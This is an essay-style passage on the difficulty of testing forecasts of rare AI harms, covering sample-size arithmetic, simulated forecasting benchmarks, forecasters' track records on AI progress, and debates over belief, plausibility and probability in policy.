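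Suppose that a certain kind of event has a true probability of 1% on each of many independent questions. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 0.1%. When the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second forecaster very slightly, because 99.9% is a little more than 99%. When it does happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by ten to one. On average, each question changes the logarithm of the odds in the first forecaster's favour by

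0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141.

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. At an average gain of 0.0141 per question, an observer who starts with no preference needs about 210 questions, on average, to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1.

The outcome of any one set of 210 questions depends heavily on luck.

| Events in 210 questions | Chance of this | Resulting odds |
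|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 6.7 to 1 for the 0.1% forecaster |
| One | 26% | 1.5 to 1 for the 1% forecaster |
| Two | 27% | 15 to 1 for the 1% forecaster |
| Three or more | 35% | At least 150 to 1 for the 1% forecaster |

The observer has only a 35% chance of reaching 20 to 1 with 210 questions, and would need about 600 for an 85% chance. If the true rate were 0.1%, it would take about 445 questions on average to favour the 0.1% forecaster by 20 to 1, because nearly all the evidence would be events not happening. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasts of extreme values in its subtitle, which says the number of exceedances (observations beyond the extreme level) "is the sample size". By that measure, 210 questions with a 1% event rate give a sample of about two.

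Larger probabilities are much easier to test. If one forecaster says 15% and another says 70%, four or five independent questions are enough on average to test them. The five-year forecasts from LEAP's experts and the prediction platforms differ by roughly this much. So the figures for moderate harms could be tested within a decade or so, if forecasters wrote enough separate questions about those harms.

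### Why AI incidents do not supply enough questions

Asking one question a year about a systemic incident would take 210 years to produce the 210 results. Organisers could instead ask about 42 sectors for five years each, but those questions would not be independent, because one faulty model could disrupt many sectors at once. Questions with different severity thresholds also overlap, since a single AI accident with 1,000 deaths would settle questions about 50, 100 and 1,000 deaths. The risk is also changing, so a result from 2027 will be weaker evidence about the AI systems of 2031 than about those of 2027.

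Earthquake researchers face a similar difficulty but have far more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking in advance whether the expected data could separate two forecasts. Its examples use between 2,000 and 20,000 yes-or-no outcomes, each with a probability of 0.1%. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament are unlikely to pass this check. Superforecasters gave an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, and experts gave it 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens, the odds that the superforecasters were right rather than the experts will rise by a factor of only 1.003.

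Scoring the questions too early can also mislead. Suppose 100 questions ask whether various accidents will happen within five years, and forecasters correctly give each accident a 10% chance. After one year about two will have happened, and those questions resolve Yes, but none of the others can resolve No before the deadline. If only the resolved questions were scored, events forecast at 10% would appear to happen every time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found a smaller bias of this kind in data on 2,018 Metaculus events. Including 35 events that had resolved ahead of schedule made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent, for the same forecasts.

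Judging forecasters only on disasters that happened creates another bias, because it favours people who always predict disaster. Researchers can avoid this by scoring every forecast and giving extra weight to extreme outcomes. However, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) found that this weighting is generally little better than ordinary scoring rules at telling forecasters apart.

### Rare events in simulated worlds

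Unlike history, a simulation can be run many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused computer simulations partway through and asked 24 language models to predict what would happen next. They then replayed each simulation 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happened gave a close estimate of its true probability.

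In a version of the city-building game SimCity, 940 of the questions were about events with a true probability of 5% or less. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated them, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%, though more capable models overestimated by less. In a strategy game, the models' average forecasts for rare events ranged from 13% to 34%, compared with a true average of 2%.

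But the models underestimated quantities that grow over time. For the longest forecasts in the strategy game, the true value exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time. If the forecasts were well calibrated, that would happen at most a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same failure when models forecast historical measles cases in the United States. A model could therefore overstate the chance of a sudden AI accident and understate how large a growing harm, such as AI-assisted fraud, will become.

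These results don't justify a fixed correction to the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Its models search the web before answering, while the models in the simulations saw only a written report and mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings. AIRO's models also gave a global catastrophe caused by AI only a 0.01% chance within a year. The size of the bias in the simulations also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. Still, the method directly tests forecasting skill on rare events, which isn't yet possible with real AI incidents.

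### The record on AI progress

Another indirect test is how well the same forecasters did on questions that have already resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Four of the 38 concerned AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
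|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Any one of them alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. Together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

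Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but in that field it made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. When a disaster is rare, a rule that always predicts "no change" can be right for decades and then miss the disaster when it happens.

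The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found almost no correlation. The results so far therefore give little reason to trust one forecaster's catastrophe estimates over another's. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030.

A more recent comparison suggests that forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.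 In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and some were Todd's own, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a tournament with questions fixed in advance. But the error is in the same direction in both comparisons. A superforecaster's low estimate of AI risk deserves less weight if it rests mainly on expecting slow progress.

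### Whether accuracy about capabilities carries over to harm

Most forecasters in Todd's comparison were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Someone who raised every forecast to allow for faster AI progress would have got those questions wrong.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar split among 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Their median forecasts were almost exact for two of five benchmarks. On one, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40% and the best AI scored 40.7%. They were much less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's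 most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The group had a mixed record on risk too. It gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would raise the one for AI acting autonomously, and both rose. It gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise, but that rose as well. These ratings describe what a model could do or help someone do, so even a perfect record on them would not show that the group could predict actual harm.

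The errors run in both directions. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

In December 2026, Nardo argued in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that political and cultural changes are harder to predict than technical ones and increasingly determine how AI will turn out. In his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the rough scale of computation used to train models. His predictions of a surge in AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological camps and AI systems that shifted people's political views mostly failed. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he worked on, is roughly on track technically, but it wrongly predicted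 that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026.

Kokotajlo foresaw the technology but overestimated its effects on society, and several of his mistakes were predictions of harm. Two scenarios are a small sample, but they show how a forecaster could be right about the first step of a causal model and wrong about the later ones.

Nardo's list of hard questions includes how the public will respond to warning shots (early incidents that reveal a danger). That response affects how fast safeguards improve. In the earlier example with growing AI use, the five-year probability of a shared failure was 9.5% with fast-improving safeguards and about 18% with slower ones. A forecaster who predicted AI's capabilities perfectly could therefore still be wrong by nearly a factor of two by misjudging the public's response.

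### The case against using the probabilities in policy

In an essay for Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against using estimates of extinction risk in policy. They write that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they could not reasonably reject. In their view, a probability can help provide that reason only if it comes from data, a well-tested theory, or a forecaster with a record of skill on this kind of question.

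A thought experiment has been used to argue that no forecasting record could show whether a forecaster overestimates very unlikely events. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Under the logarithmic score, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

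So many questions are needed partly because the two forecasters answer different ones, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, the method behind the figure of 210 would give about 120,000 questions, of which roughly 1,200 would concern events with a chance below 1%. That is far fewer, but AI incidents still won't supply 1,200 such questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high, partly because they suspect self-selection among both forecasters and AI researchers. They also argue that uncertain forecasters have reason to choose the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that happens. This second argument is weaker, because someone who thinks 0.01% and 2% are equally likely to be right should say about 1%, which is also the fair price for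 a bet on the event.

Readers may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate of AI doom optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower. They fear that experts express vague worries as precise figures, which policymakers then interpret as vague worries again. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

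In October 2026 the economist and writer Tim Harford argued that people often make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, and that even an accurate forecast can leave out what a decision depends on. For example, planners at a mainframe computer company carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think enough about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. A correct 5% forecast for "an AI disaster" would have the same weakness if it didn't help a hospital decide whether to prepare for a cyberattack or a faulty model update.

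Harford is less critical of forecasts about smaller losses of life or money, because people can observe those losses and may learn something from them about larger risks.

### Two replies

One reply is that decisions imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a backup system for approving payments would cost forty banks a total of $20 million a year and prevent a $2 billion loss if their shared AI model failed. On average, the backup pays for itself if the chance of failure is above 1% a year. A regulator who declines to require it is acting as if the chance were lower. The regulator could have other reasons, such as doubting that the backup would work, but those are also judgements about probability.

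Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help even if the risk is negligible doesn't avoid this, because it would rule out the backup, which is worth buying only if the risk is above 1%. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty also applies to their own prediction that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and that policies should help if the risk is high as well as if it is low.

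But the reply shows only that the regulator needs to know whether the risk is above 1%, which may not require an exact figure. The earlier causal model gave a 0.6% yearly chance that a bad update would stop payments, with a possible range from about 0.04% to nearly 10%. If the backup cost $500,000 a year, it would be worth buying at any probability above 0.025%, and the whole range is above that. If it cost $300 million, the break-even probability would be 15%, so it wouldn't be worth buying even at the top of the range. At $20 million, the break-even probability is 1%, which falls within the range, so the estimate can't settle whether to buy the backup.

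The other reply is that rough estimates can still rank risks. If one risk is between 1% and 5% and another is between 0.01% and 0.1%, the first is more likely. An error that affects both equally doesn't change their order, so a panel that exaggerates every risk fivefold can still rank them correctly. The ranking may be wrong if the ranges overlap or if the errors differ from one risk to another. In the Delphi study, for instance, some risks may have reached the "catastrophic" level through financial losses and others through political harm, so their order might change if only deaths counted.

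Both replies are more persuasive for systemic incidents than for extinction. Records of outages provide a rough starting point, and a backup payment system barely restricts anyone's freedom. A ban on training new AI models would restrict people much more, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it would need a better justification than a median of people's guesses.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

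In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests giving more than one number. Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Someone who has inspected every side of a die is uncertain only about how it will land, while someone who hasn't seen all the sides is also uncertain about the die itself. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance.

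Imagine a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three sides could have anything on them. Three similar questions about the next roll have different answers.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? | 1/6 | One side definitely has a star |
| What is the probability of a star? | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |
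| How plausible is a star? | 4/6 | Only two sides definitely have no star |

The first answer is the *belief*, which here means the strength of the evidence in favour. The third is the *plausibility*, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against. The gap between them, 3/6, is the ignorance due to the three unseen sides. If all six sides were visible, belief, plausibility and probability would be equal.

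Evidence can support a claim to a degree of 80% without supporting the opposite claim to a degree of 20%. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder, the accusation supports guilt to a degree of 80%. The other 20% is the chance that the witness is unreliable, in which case the accusation is not evidence of either guilt or innocence.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for a catastrophe (C), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). Very different sets of numbers can produce the same probability, such as 25%.

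| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Poorly informed expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts can both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25% for different reasons. One has all the relevant information, while the other knows almost nothing and relies on the little evidence available, which suggests odds of three to one against. More research could easily change the second expert's estimate but shouldn't change the first's. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which kind of estimate it is.

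However, Lohn's formula for probability leaves out ignorance, which is only one way to handle it. Another common method divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would give the second expert a probability of 49.9%. For an expert with 25% evidence in favour, none against and 75% ignorance, Lohn's formula gives 100%, which few people would accept as a summary of that expert's view. When ignorance is large, the probability therefore depends mostly on the rule for handling it.

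Separating the numbers can also show where people disagree. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median was about 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. Lohn points out that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would then have had 49.95% evidence against and 50% ignorance, and the concerned group 0.15% evidence against and 99.8% ignorance. In that case the groups would agree about the evidence for danger and should argue about the reasons to expect safety. But nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and their arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

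The method is less helpful for combining several experts' answers. If one expert says 15% and another says 20%, an ordinary pooled estimate would be about 17%. With belief and plausibility, the result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on which rule the analyst uses. Dempster's rule drops the part where the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn uses logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between their answers.

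| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Mostly ignorance, with each expert treated as 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, but with shared evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

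Depending on the rule, the same two answers therefore produce a belief from 3% to 32% and a plausibility from 4.2% to 100%. Lohn calls the variety of rules an important shortcoming. Asking the two extra questions would remove much of the guesswork about what the experts meant, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule.

### What a decision-maker still lacks

Belief and plausibility are no easier to test than probability. Lohn accepts that they, too, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice with them. They could also cause new misunderstandings, because a plausibility of 99.7% can sound like near certainty when it means only that there is almost no evidence against the event.

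The regulator also cannot decide from these numbers alone whether to buy the $20 million backup. If belief in a failure this year is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%, the break-even probability of 1% lies between them. A cautious regulator might buy the backup because failure is plausible, while another might wait for stronger evidence.

The regulator also needs to know how large the losses could be. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, argues that a small error in a probability can accompany an unlimited error in the amount of harm. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 10% chance of an AI incident costing at least $1 billion. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, the average incident of that size or larger costs $3 billion. With an exponent of 1.1 it costs $11 billion, and with an exponent of 1 or less the average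 is infinite unless something limits the losses. Past scores can't fully settle which exponent is right, because no proper scoring rule can reliably detect that a forecast is wrong about the most extreme values, as *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) notes.

A single forecast also doesn't show the effect of the policy itself. A reader of the Normal Tech essay pointed out that it is hard to define what AI risk would be without any safety measures, because companies also make their systems more reliable to sell them. A regulator therefore needs two forecasts, one that assumes the new rule and one that doesn't, and the difference between them matters more than either figure.

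A single number is enough when the event is well defined and every reasonable estimate leads to the same decision. Otherwise, forecasters should also publish a range and say how much evidence they have. If most of the range comes from ignorance, reducing that ignorance may be the best use of money. For example, the forty banks could switch off their shared AI model for a morning and try to approve payments without it. This would replace one guess in the causal model, the 20% chance that they have no other way to approve payments in time, with an observation.
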